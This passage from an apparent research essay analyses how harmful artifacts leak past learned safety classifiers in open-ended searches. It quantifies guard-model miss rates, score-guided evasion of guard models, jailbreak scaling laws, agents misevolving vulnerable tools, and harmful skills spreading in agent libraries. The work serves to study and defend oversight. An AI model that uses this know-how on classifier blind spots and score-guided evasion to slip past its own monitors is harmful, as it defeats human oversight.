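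### Crossing a rejected region

Verdict feedback turns novelty search into a search for novelty among artifacts that meet a minimal criterion. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed this kind of search in 2010, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They described natural evolution as a process that finds many ways to do the same thing, which is to survive and reproduce. When the criterion is a safety gate, the search looks for many different ways to pass the gate. Most of those ways are harmless, and whether the search ever reaches the harmful ones depends on what lies between them and the harmless ones.

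In a simple example, artifacts lie along a line. The gate accepts those at positions 0 to 10, which are harmless, and rejects the harmful ones at 11 and 12. Artifacts from 13 onwards are also harmful, but the gate accepts them because they are so unlike the training examples. The archive starts with one artifact in each cell from 0 to 10.

If every proposal lies one step from its parent, the search never reaches 13, however long it runs, even though the gate is wrong about everything beyond 12. The artifact at 10 can produce one at 11, but the gate rejects it, so it leaves no descendants. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* describes the same effect as a nuisance, because when a criterion is too stringent, it is hard to alter a passing artifact without breaking the criterion, and the search wastes many evaluations. With a safety gate, this effect is useful because it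 keeps the search out of the region the gate misclassifies.

Now suppose the steps run from −3 to +3, excluding zero, with every parent and every step equally likely. Of the 11 × 6 = 66 combinations of parent and step, only a step of +3 from position 10 lands on 13. Each proposal therefore has a 1 in 66 chance of crossing, and the chance that none of 300 proposals crosses is about 1%.

The rate depends a lot on the search, even when the classifier stays the same. Positions 0 and 10 have neighbors on only one side, so a novelty search would favor them as parents. If it used only those two, one proposal in 12 would cross. If the search instead chose parents evenly and took steps of up to six in either direction, 10 of the 132 combinations of parent and step would cross, or about 1 in 13.

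A search that receives no feedback can pass through 11 and 12 even with steps of one, because it breeds from rejected artifacts as readily as from accepted ones. Verdict feedback can therefore protect an archive as well as endanger it. The protection disappears if the search keeps rejected artifacts as parents, as some methods deliberately do. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites with two archives, one for artifacts that satisfy the designer's constraints and one for artifacts that don't. The search ranks the failures by how close they came to passing, and any offspring that pass move to the other archive. DeLeNoX did the same with novelty search. This works well for exact constraints, such as whether a spaceship's parts fit together, because anything that passes really does satisfy them. With a learned gate,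 the ranking amounts to score feedback and would help the search cross the region that had blocked it.

The barrier is also harder to build in a space with many dimensions than on a line. Two cells are enough to block a line, but in many dimensions the rejected region must surround the harmless artifacts on every side, because a search taking small steps could get through a single gap.

### Language models take large steps

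Traditional searches make small changes to an artifact, such as altering a few numbers in a robot's controller or a few pixels in a picture. A language model that rewrites a stored program may change its structure and purpose in one step, and the result will usually still run. Even if the designer asks for small edits, one of them can greatly change what the program does. Searches that use a language model this way are much closer to the example with large steps, so a rejected region offers little protection.

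They can also produce harmful artifacts that nobody asked for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight language models. The first task in each pair was innocent, such as unpacking a compressed file into a folder, and the agent could write and save a complete tool for it. The second was similar but had a possible security problem. The saved tool was itself vulnerable in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Each pair targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the rates for ordinary tasks are probably lower.

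A language model rated 65.5% of the second tasks unsafe overall. In nearly half of those, the tool was sound but the agent had used it carelessly, so a check of the tool alone would have given no grounds for rejecting it.

Rewarding performance can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, a system revised an agent's workflow for 20 rounds, guided only by results on ordinary programming problems. In a separate safety test, the share of harmful programming requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% before the revisions to 83.1% afterwards. The final workflow looked innocuous. It made three attempts at each task and picked one, but the selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the more harmful one. These experiments show that h can rise when nothing rewards harm, but they provide no evidence about m because they had no gate and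 didn't reward novelty.

### How near the errors lie

Even a search that takes large steps would seldom reach the classifier's misses if they lay far from ordinary artifacts. But Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres", showed that a classifier's errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input. They used a deliberately simple problem in which a neural network has to learn which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre, radii of 1 and 1.3, and sit in 500 dimensions.

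After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then searched along the inner sphere from random starting points and found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is geometrical. In n dimensions, a random point's height along any chosen axis follows a bell curve with a width of about 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. Suppose the errors form a cap around the north pole that covers a share μ of the surface. The edge of the cap is then at a height of about

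Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With n = 500 and μ = 1%, this is 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.1 away from an error. An older theorem says that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from other points on average, so any other arrangement brings them at least as close. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, to 0.21.

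The theorem assumes that the data cover the whole sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors after the same training in spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. They also found that handwritten digits don't obey a similar limit. A hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of digits can lie 6.59 away on average, whereas the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were 1.3 away. Real classifiers could therefore become much harder to mislead without becoming more accurate on ordinary examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical failures by itself.

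Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a classifier can withstand small changes to its inputs only if nearly all the examples of at least one class lie in a tiny region of the input space. If every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart, such a classifier exists, though the proof gives no general way to find it. Photographs and ordinary prose are probably concentrated like this, but an archive may not stay that way, because novelty search rewards artifacts that lie outside crowded regions.

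Even so, nearby errors threaten an archive less than their closeness suggests. Gilmer and colleagues found theirs by following the network's training signal, which is more informative than a score. Without that signal, closeness doesn't make errors easier to find. If a random point on the sphere moves a fixed distance in a random direction along the surface, it arrives at another random point, and the chance that this point is an error is still μ. Since 10 million random points on the inner sphere produced no errors, μ there is probably below 3 in 10 million.

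If the inner sphere stands for harmful artifacts, the theorem gives the distance from a harmful artifact that the gate catches to one that it misses. A search that sees scores and keeps its failures can take that short step, but a search with verdict feedback can't, because it never breeds from an artifact that the gate caught.

### Guard models on unfamiliar inputs

The geometry concerns inputs of the same kind as the training data, but a search for novelty will also produce other kinds. Recent tests of guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, suggest that the miss rate can rise a great deal on these inputs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on two collections. It caught 85% of violations in a curated set and 54% of violations in agent tasks, with false rejection rates of 9% and 10%. The miss rate tripled, from 15% to 46%, but an operator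 who tracked only false rejections would not notice because their rate hardly changed. By the odds formula in the first section, using this model as the entry test would cut the odds of harm about sixfold on the curated set and only about twofold on the agent tasks.

A change of format can reduce a classifier's performance even more. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of agents at work and on two sets of cases that the model must judge by a written policy. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful cases and most of what it flags is harmful. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers, a small model called Qwen3Guard scored between 66 and 86. The table shows its scores and those of other models on the less familiar formats.

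| Model | Agent records | Policy violations | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| Small Qwen3Guard after retraining | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The larger Qwen3Guard was no better than the small one on agent records. The general-purpose models did much better than the untreated guards, and newer ones would probably do better still. The small model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2 to 9 percentage points on the familiar tests and 40 to 49 points on the unfamiliar ones. Sending human reviewers only the cases the model is unsure about would therefore miss many of the errors.

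The last row supports the case for retraining. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases, rewrote them as conversations and agent records, and trained the small model to treat all versions of a case alike. The model then matched GPT-5.2 on agent records and did almost as well as before on the ordinary tests. But the cases were familiar, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method covers new kinds of harm.

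How much harm a classifier catches also depends on the subject. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models on eight subjects. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of violations in cybersecurity but under 4% of those based on the EU's AI Act. Some of this gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as harm, since a model can't enforce rules that its developers never meant it to cover. None of the 19 models caught more than 56% of the harmful examples in code, which is harder to explain this way and is worrying for an archive of programs.

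A classifier's performance doesn't always collapse on unfamiliar data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that scored 87.5 on one collection of prompts after training on examples from that collection, and 82.1 after training on a different collection in the same format. An archive's operator could therefore convert every artifact into the format the classifier handles best before testing it, though reducing a program to a short description may leave out the harmful part.

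Explicitly asking for a safety assessment also helps. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7% of the time. When the agents were told to assess each project's safety first, two of the models refused 69% of the time. An entry test with that refusal rate would still miss nearly a third of the malicious projects.

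Based on these tests, m probably rises as a search moves away from familiar artifacts, even if the search never receives the classifier's verdicts. But the tests all compare one fixed collection with another, so they can't show whether breeding from accepted artifacts makes m rise faster.

### An experiment that would settle it

To separate these effects, an experimenter could run the same search under four conditions.

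| Condition | What the search receives |
|---|---|
| No gate | Nothing, while the classifier records its verdicts in the background |
| Random gate | Random rejections, as frequent as the classifier's |
| Pass/fail gate | The classifier's verdicts |
| Visible score | The verdicts and scores, with a preference for parents that look safer |

Independent reviewers would then judge samples of accepted and rejected proposals from each run, without knowing the run's condition or the classifier's verdict. They need the rejected proposals because a count of leaks alone can't show whether h or m has changed.

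If the background classifier's miss rate rises in the run with no gate, the search for novelty alone has moved beyond what the classifier can judge. The random gate shows how much losing some proposals changes the search by itself. If the miss rate is higher with the pass/fail gate than with the random gate, selection is favoring the classifier's errors. If the pass/fail gate instead produces fewer leaks, the rejected regions are acting as barriers to the search. Any further rise in the miss rate in the run with the visible score comes from optimizing that score.

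The random gate is a useful comparison only if the classifier rejects a substantial share of proposals, since a random gate that rejects 1% would barely differ from no gate. The random gate also scatters its rejections, whereas a classifier tends to reject whole regions, so a fifth run could reject everything in a few randomly chosen cells to isolate the effect of closing off regions.

Chance strongly affects any single search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running an open-ended search for a fixed time, then splitting it into copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. The same procedure would suit this experiment, with several runs of each condition starting from copies of one archive so that an early accident in one run wouldn't decide the result.

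The main obstacle is the number of reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the experimenter needs about 435 harmful proposals in each condition, and more if many of them are related. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers must check about 435,000 proposals per condition. A harmless stand-in would take much less work. For example, the experimenter could train the gate to keep out stories about birds, using only some kinds of bird, and reviewers could label most stories at a glance. Because a bird is easier to define than a harm, failing this test would be stronger evidence against the gate than passing would be in its favor.

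## How fast harmful artifacts labelled safe would accumulate

An operator deciding whether to run a search for months needs a rough idea of how many harmful artifacts the classifier will label safe. People who trust a well-built classifier expect them to accumulate slowly, while people who worry about selection expect the rate to rise as the search goes on.

The simplest estimate gives every proposal the same chance p of becoming a leak. After N proposals, the expected number of leaks is

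Np

and, if the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the first section's example, 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the gate misses 5% of those, so p is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. This assumes the archive stores every harmful artifact the gate accepts. MAP-Elites would discard some because their cells already held better artifacts, so p would be lower. At 1 in 20,000, a million proposals would produce about 50 leaks. The chance of at least one leak would reach 50% after about 13,900 proposals and 95% after about 60,000.

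Avoiding leaks altogether is much harder than keeping them few. A 99% chance of no leaks in a million proposals requires p to be about 1 in 100 million. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the gate can miss only 1 in 100,000 harmful proposals, a miss rate 5,000 times lower than in the example. Anthropic's probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, which is about 1,400 times that limit, although plain harmful artifacts should be easier to catch.

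The formula for the expected number of leaks holds even if the proposals are related, but the formula for the chance of at least one leak assumes they are independent. Leaks in an archive probably come in clumps, because a classifier that mislabels one artifact tends to mislabel similar ones. If leaks came in independent clumps of ten, a million proposals would still produce 50 leaks on average, but the chance of no leaks would be about 0.7% instead of practically zero.

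p may not stay constant either. If h and m change during the run, the expected number of leaks is the sum of h × m over all the proposals, which allows a rough comparison of the three positions. With h fixed at 1 in 1,000 and m at 5%, a million proposals give 50 leaks. If selection pushes m up steadily from 5% to 50%, the average is 27.5% and the total is 275. If m rises at the same rate but developers retrain the classifier after every 100,000 proposals, bringing m back to 5% each time, the total is about 73. The rise to 50% is invented, and the Go and handwritten-digit experiments give some reason to doubt that retraining would fully restore the old miss rate. But the example shows that frequent retraining can prevent most of the extra leaks even if m starts rising again after each retraining.

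### When some cells are much safer than others

A gate may be nearly perfect on poems and poor on network scripts, so p will differ between the cells of the archive. If the search tries all cells equally often, the expected total number of leaks depends only on the average p. The differences between cells still affect how many cells contain a leak and how much an operator can conclude from a long period without leaks.

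Take one cell and count each proposal that lands in it as a try. The chance that k tries produce no leak is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. For any single cell, this falls exponentially. To get the share of all cells that are still clean, average over the cells, with g(p) as the density of cells at each value of p:

share of cells without a leak ≈ ∫ g(p) e^(−pk) dp

When k is large, a cell contributes to this only if its p is very small, so only the shape of g near zero matters. Suppose that g(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b above zero. Substituting u = pk turns the integral into

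C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just the value of the integral that remains and doesn't depend on k. The share of clean cells therefore falls as k^(−b), a power law, even though every individual cell follows an exponential. Less formally, the cells still clean after k tries are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of cells with a p that low is proportional to (1/k)^b.

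Power laws fall slowly. With b = 0.3, going from a thousand tries per cell to a million multiplies the share of clean cells by 1,000^(−0.3), or about 0.13. If 40% of cells were clean at the start of that stretch, 5% would be clean at the end. Had all cells shared a single p, the share would have fallen from 40% to 0.4^1000, a decimal that begins with nearly 400 zeros. (In an archive of 1,000 cells, a million tries per cell means a billion proposals.)

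A cell that has been clean for k tries has about an 81% chance of staying clean for another k, since 2^(−0.3) is 0.81. So as long as the power law holds, about a fifth of the cells that are still clean get their first leak each time the run doubles in length.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues worked out this mechanism in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They wanted to explain why language models' average failure rate on a set of maths problems fell as a power law with repeated attempts, although the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. Repeated attempts to get chatbots to answer harmful requests showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density like p^(b−1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so we can infer from such a power law that very hard items make up the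 tail.

The fitted values of b ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across six chatbots, tested on 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts at each, so b = 0.3 is plausible. Over a thousandfold increase in attempts, these values would shrink the remainder to between 3% and 17% of its earlier size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model with b of 0.31, the fitted curve leaves about 33% of requests without a harmful answer after a thousand attempts and 18% after 10,000, where the data end. Extrapolated to a million attempts, the curve would leave 4.5%.

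A seventh model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, didn't follow a power law. It eventually complied with every request within the limit, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

These chatbots relied on their own training to refuse, with no separate gate. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that power laws are common in such tests partly because benchmark designers deliberately include items of varied difficulty and partly because researchers like to report neat patterns. Nobody chooses an archive's cells to be hard or easy for a classifier. The derivation also applies to an archive, but the archive's value of b might be quite different, and its cells might not follow a power law at all.

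### A minimum risk, or none

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, extend the analysis to cases where even the safest items carry some risk. In their formula, the share of items with no success after k attempts falls as

A k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

Here A is a constant, ν plays the same role as b, and μ is roughly the smallest risk per attempt that any item has. If μ is zero, some items are almost perfectly safe and the power law continues indefinitely. If μ is above zero, the power law lasts only until k reaches about 1/μ, after which the exponential factor dominates. Suppose every cell of an archive has a leak probability of at least 1 in 100,000. After a thousand tries the exponential factor is still 0.99, so an operator would notice nothing unusual. After a million tries it is 0.00005, and practically every cell has leaked.

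In experiments by Halder and colleagues, stronger attacks moved smaller models from the slow regime to the fast one, while a more capable commercial model stayed close to a power law even under attack. The experiments did not include added defences such as a gate, so nobody knows which regime a gated archive would be in.

Some cells might also have a p of exactly zero, because no harmful artifact fits them or because the gate catches every one that does. The share of clean cells would then level off. The table compares these possibilities for the cells that are clean after a thousand tries.

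| Leak probabilities of the cells | Share of those cells still clean after a million tries |
|---|---|
| Power law with b = 0.3 | 13% |
| The same, with a minimum of 1 in 100,000 | 0.0006% |
| Half can never leak, the rest follow the power law | 56% |

The first position needs something like the bottom row, with a much larger share of cells that can never leak. But k tries are too few to tell whether a cell's p is zero or far below 1/k. All three archives in the table would look much the same after a thousand tries.

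### Forecasting leaks from a small sample

If an operator tests a thousand proposals and finds no leaks, the 3/n rule for audits implies that the leak rate p is probably below 0.3%. That could still mean up to 3,000 leaks in a million proposals.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small sample by measuring how close each test came to failing. It estimates the probability that each query to a chatbot produces a harmful answer, even if no answer in the test was harmful, and then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

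Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^(−6) probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 queries that had never produced a harmful answer. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on suitable logarithmic scales and extend it.

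The test of the method used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 900 queries predicted the highest probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the models and sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that were too low, which give a developer false comfort, made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

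An archive's operator would care more about the chance of any failure in a long run than about the single riskiest query. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. With an error that large, an estimate of 50 leaks could mean anywhere from about 3 to 1,000. Such a forecast may be accurate enough for deciding whether to plan for a few leaks or for thousands, but it can't certify that an archive has none.

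The method would need some adapting for an archive. A gate normally returns the same result each time it runs on the same artifact, so repeating the test adds no information. The operator could instead breed a hundred offspring from each stored parent, without storing them, and estimate the chance that one of that parent's offspring is a leak. Jones and colleagues could often read probabilities directly from the model, and when they had to sample answers, they checked them automatically for keywords. Reviewers of an archive would have to judge the offspring themselves, which for 1,000 parents could mean nearly 100,000 reviews.

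A more basic problem is that the method assumes later queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt and that people may start using a model in new ways. An open-ended search violates this assumption by design. Updating the forecasts continuously during deployment, as Jones and colleagues suggest, would help, but the operator could trust each forecast only for the near future.

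### What automated searches have achieved

The forecasts leave out searches that adapt to a classifier, and two studies from 2026 measured how well such searches do. One, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), allowed twelve rounds of automated revision, after which seven leading models acting as moderators accepted 80.3% of harmful texts on average and a group of smaller models accepted 91.2%.

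Those rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary content, because the study began with 5,002 real posts that had already got past the moderation of online platforms. They also vary by subject, with the leading models accepting 62.5% of abusive texts but 91.7% of pornographic ones. Extra training on real moderation data barely helped the smaller models. One model's rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, and two others got slightly worse. Jian and colleagues trained them on a fixed collection, so the result is weak evidence about retraining against each new round of attacks, but it suggests that more labelled examples alone may not be enough.

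The other study, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), allowed the search up to 300 scored calls to the classifier for each harmful item. The search got 47 of 50 items past a guard model retrained to resist attack and 34 of 50 past a variant of it. The guard had flagged all these items before the search began. With only 50 items, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98% for the retrained guard and from 54% to 79% for the variant.

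A comparison within the study is more useful here than either rate. Another search tried 684 fixed alternatives for each item without using the scores, and it got only 4 of the 50 past the retrained guard. That was less than a tenth of the guided search's success, with more than twice as many tries. The scores may not account for the whole difference, since the guided search also had extra material and used some of it in every success. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain without the scores.

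Kanwat also tested the guards without any attack. Five small guard models missed between 10.7% and 72% of harmful items, so a 5% miss rate looks optimistic. The guard that missed 10.7% also wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless items, while the one that missed 72% wrongly flagged only 2.8%.

### Three estimates for a million proposals

The table puts the undirected example beside the rates for paid red teamers and for a search guided by scores.

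| Kind of search | What the number counts | Number per million |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected, if 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the gate misses 5% | Leaks | 50 |
| Paid red teamers, at the lowest rate in Cunningham and colleagues' tests | Serious vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Guided by scores, if each search succeeds in 300 calls | Harmful items accepted after an initial rejection | Up to about 3,300 |

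The rates for undirected search and expert red teaming count different things, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't mean that the search is ten times as dangerous as a team of determined experts. A leak is a single artifact, whereas a serious vulnerability is a strategy that someone can use repeatedly. If the rate counted individual harmful answers in Anthropic's prototype test, human red teaming would score about 5,000 per million instead of 5.

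The figure of 5 is also very uncertain, because it rests on a single discovery. Including harmless use in the denominator would have made the system look safer, so Cunningham and colleagues tried to exclude it by counting only attempts from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

The figure of 50 is uncertain because both of its inputs are assumptions. With the miss rates that Kanwat measured, it would be between 107 and 720. The harmful share of proposals is even less certain than the miss rate, because nobody seems to have measured it for a long open-ended search. The next table shows how much the figure changes with these two inputs.

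| Harmful share of proposals | Leaks if the gate misses 5% | Leaks if the gate misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The bottom row is plausible, since the earlier example of a search spread evenly over a map had a rate of 1 in 20. An operator who wants a better estimate should therefore measure h first.

The 3,300 figure is a million divided by 300. At the success rates Kanwat measured, it would be about 3,100 for the retrained guard and 2,300 for the variant. Both figures could be higher, because 300 was the most calls a search could make, and one that succeeded early could move on to another item. However, each of these searches started from something harmful. An open-ended search would first have to come across a harmful artifact and then have some reason to keep working on it.

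A fairer comparison of the two kinds of feedback starts both from the same undirected search, in which 1,000 of a million proposals are harmful. With verdict feedback, 50 of these get through, and the 950 rejected ones leave no descendants. If the search instead receives scores, keeps the rejected artifacts and spends up to 300 calls on each, it makes at most 285,000 additional calls. At a success rate of 47 in 50, another 893 harmful artifacts get through, for a total of 943. With verdict feedback alone, the search would need about 19 million proposals to get that many through.

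So the kind of feedback can easily matter more than the length of the run. Doubling N doubles the leaks, while showing the search its scores could multiply them by 19, if it has a reason to pursue harmful artifacts that nearly pass. A search for novelty alone may never have such a reason. But a designer who lets the search favour parents with safer scores supplies one, and may well do so in the belief that this makes the archive safer. (None of these totals include harmful descendants bred from the leaks themselves.)

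### Lessons from fuzzing

Software testers have for years run long searches for rare failures by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until it crashes. Many fuzzers keep an archive much like that of a divergent search. They add inputs that reach a new part of the program's code, and alter stored inputs to make new ones.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two such fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that rediscovering known bugs is cheap, since twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. New bugs are a different matter. Finding them at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines, so if a hundredfold increase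 turns up five new bugs, the next hundredfold increase will turn up about five more at best. (Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the times in their data, as if machines could share discoveries instantly. Real machines would do somewhat worse.)

They explain this with a formula close to the ones above. If each input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

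S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

which is the chance of at least one success, added up over all the bugs. Suppose there are as many bugs with a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on down the scale. Each tenfold increase in n then finds about the same number of new bugs. This corresponds to a value of b close to zero, and it can last only until the fuzzer reaches the rarest bug.

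For an archive, the formula describes how many different kinds of leak appear, while the total number of leaks still grows in proportion to N. For example, a gate might have four kinds of error, which let through 45, 4.5, 0.45 and 0.045 harmful artifacts per million proposals, for a total of 50 per million, as before. A run of a million proposals would probably produce two of the four kinds. A run of ten million would produce about 500 leaks but probably only one more kind.

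This somewhat supports the third position. If developers found the two most common kinds of error and removed them by retraining, the leak rate would fall from 50 per million to about 0.5. They would struggle to find the other two kinds, but might not need to. However, retraining can introduce new errors, as it did with the handwritten-digit networks, and developers would then have a new set of common kinds to find.

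A bug found by fuzzing is also easier to notice than a leak through the gate, because the program crashes. A leak looks like any other accepted artifact, so a common kind of error could go on for a long time before an audit caught it.

Slow gains can also speed up. In one program, libxml2, the amount of code that the fuzzer had reached unexpectedly rose late in the run. When Böhme and Falk kept the fuzzer running for three months, they found two separate phases of steady growth. An archive could behave the same way if its search crossed a rejected region and reached a large area that the gate misjudges, and an operator who had extrapolated from the earlier curve would not have foreseen the rise.

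Changing the searcher can also make a forecast wrong. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests, from a tentative model, that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes an AI-led search of the Firefox browser in which about 112 reports led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. For Firefox 150, it lists 271 vulnerabilities, 180 of them high-severity. These totals are consistent with the fuzzing result, because each pᵢ depends on the way of searching, and a bug that a fuzzer would hit once in a billion inputs may be fairly easy to find for a model that can read the code. So an operator who switches an open-ended search to a newer language model should measure the leak rate again rather than rely on the old estimate.

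## What happens after a harmful artifact is accepted

The estimates so far cover only leaks that the search never breeds from, each of which is a single error. The search may also breed from a leak, so the operator needs to know how many of its offspring will be leaks too.

Epidemiologists ask much the same thing about a disease, and they answer with a reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For an archive, let R be the average number of new leaks among the direct offspring of one leak:

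R = n · s · a

A leak is a harmful artifact that the gate has accepted into the archive. Each leak produces R = nsa new leaks, where n is the number of offspring it has while it is in the archive, s is the share of them that are still harmful, and a is the share of those harmful offspring that the gate accepts and the archive stores. With 20 offspring, 40% of them harmful and 30% of those accepted and stored, R is 2.4. At that rate, one leak leads to about 80 leaks in the fifth generation of offspring alone.

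If the gate accepts only 10% of the harmful offspring, R is 0.8 and each generation is smaller than the last. The total, including the original leak, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is 5. The 50 first leaks per million proposals in the earlier estimate would become about 250. That is worse than 50, but it stops there. At R = 0.95 the total would be 1,000, so an operator needs R to be well below 1 and not just below it.

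In this example, a leak has eight harmful offspring, so R exceeds 1 once the gate accepts more than one in eight. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents that each ask eight times for permission to start a copy of themselves. When agents averaged 0.9 approvals each, no population reached 100,000 agents. At 1.1 approvals, 21% did, even though the approver still refused about 86% of requests. Similarly, a gate can reject most of a leak's harmful offspring and still fail to contain the lineage.

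The number of harmful offspring can also vary widely around the average. If each of the 20 offspring independently has a 12% chance of becoming a leak, R is 2.4 and about 10% of lineages die out. If instead four leaks in five have no harmful offspring in the archive and the fifth has 12, R is still 2.4, but about 82% of lineages die out. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which tracked harmful content spreading between agents, found a pattern closer to the second case. Of 318 infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the infections. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the stored artifacts that have the most offspring.

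### What raises and lowers R

Plain MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the occupied cells. In a grid of 1,000 cells, a leak has to hold its cell for about 20,000 proposals to have 20 offspring, and in a grid of 100,000 cells it has to hold on for two million. A large archive therefore slows a leak down. (If the archive instead keeps everything and grows with each proposal, a leak's expected number of offspring is only the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Growth from 10,000 artifacts to a million gives it 4.6 offspring, and R is about 0.55.)

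Replacement matters even more. Once every cell is full, each newly stored artifact displaces an old one, so the average artifact leaves exactly one stored offspring before being displaced. If a leak leaves no more stored offspring than average and 40% of them are still harmful, R is at most about 0.4. For R to reach 1, the leak would have to leave at least 2.5 times as many stored offspring as the average artifact.

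This is a good argument for the first position. In a full archive, harmful lineages can't keep growing unless the search selects harmful artifacts more often than others or those artifacts perform better, as skills that skip security checks might. The argument doesn't cover an archive that is still filling up, because an empty cell accepts any artifact that passes the classifier.

Many searches pick some parents more often than others. The puzzle-writing system ACES, for example, favoured cells for rare combinations of skills. If a search chooses a leak as a parent five times as often as the average artifact, R is five times as high.

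The gate's average miss rate is the wrong value for a, because a leak's offspring resemble something the gate has already missed. With the 5% from the first section's example, R would be 0.4 and each leak would lead to fewer than two leaks in all. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted harmful skills in the library of a coding agent that writes new skills by imitating stored ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 25% of the planted skills but only 2% of the harmful skills the agent then wrote. A classifier for malicious instructions flagged all the planted skills and 11% of the agent's harmful ones, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless skills. A conventional code scanner flagged all the planted skills and 85% of the agent's harmful ones.

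The planted skills were designed to spread, so accidental leaks would probably spread less. But if a gate misses 89% of a leak's harmful offspring, a leak that produces two of them will have an average of 1.78 accepted, which puts R above 1.

Wu and colleagues also tested removing the planted skills. With three of the six language models, the agent kept producing harmful skills because its own copies were still in the library. With Qwen3, 68% of tasks in the fifth round added a new harmful skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied harmful code 67% of the times it saw a planted skill, compared with 60% for Gemma 4, yet harmful skills died out with DeepSeek and persisted with Gemma. Gemma wrote general-purpose skills that kept matching later tasks, while DeepSeek's were so specialised that they competed with each other for the same few tasks.

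Their version of R had predicted growth for DeepSeek because they measured how often each skill would come up before the copies began to crowd each other out. An operator who estimates R from a leak's first few offspring could similarly overestimate or underestimate it.

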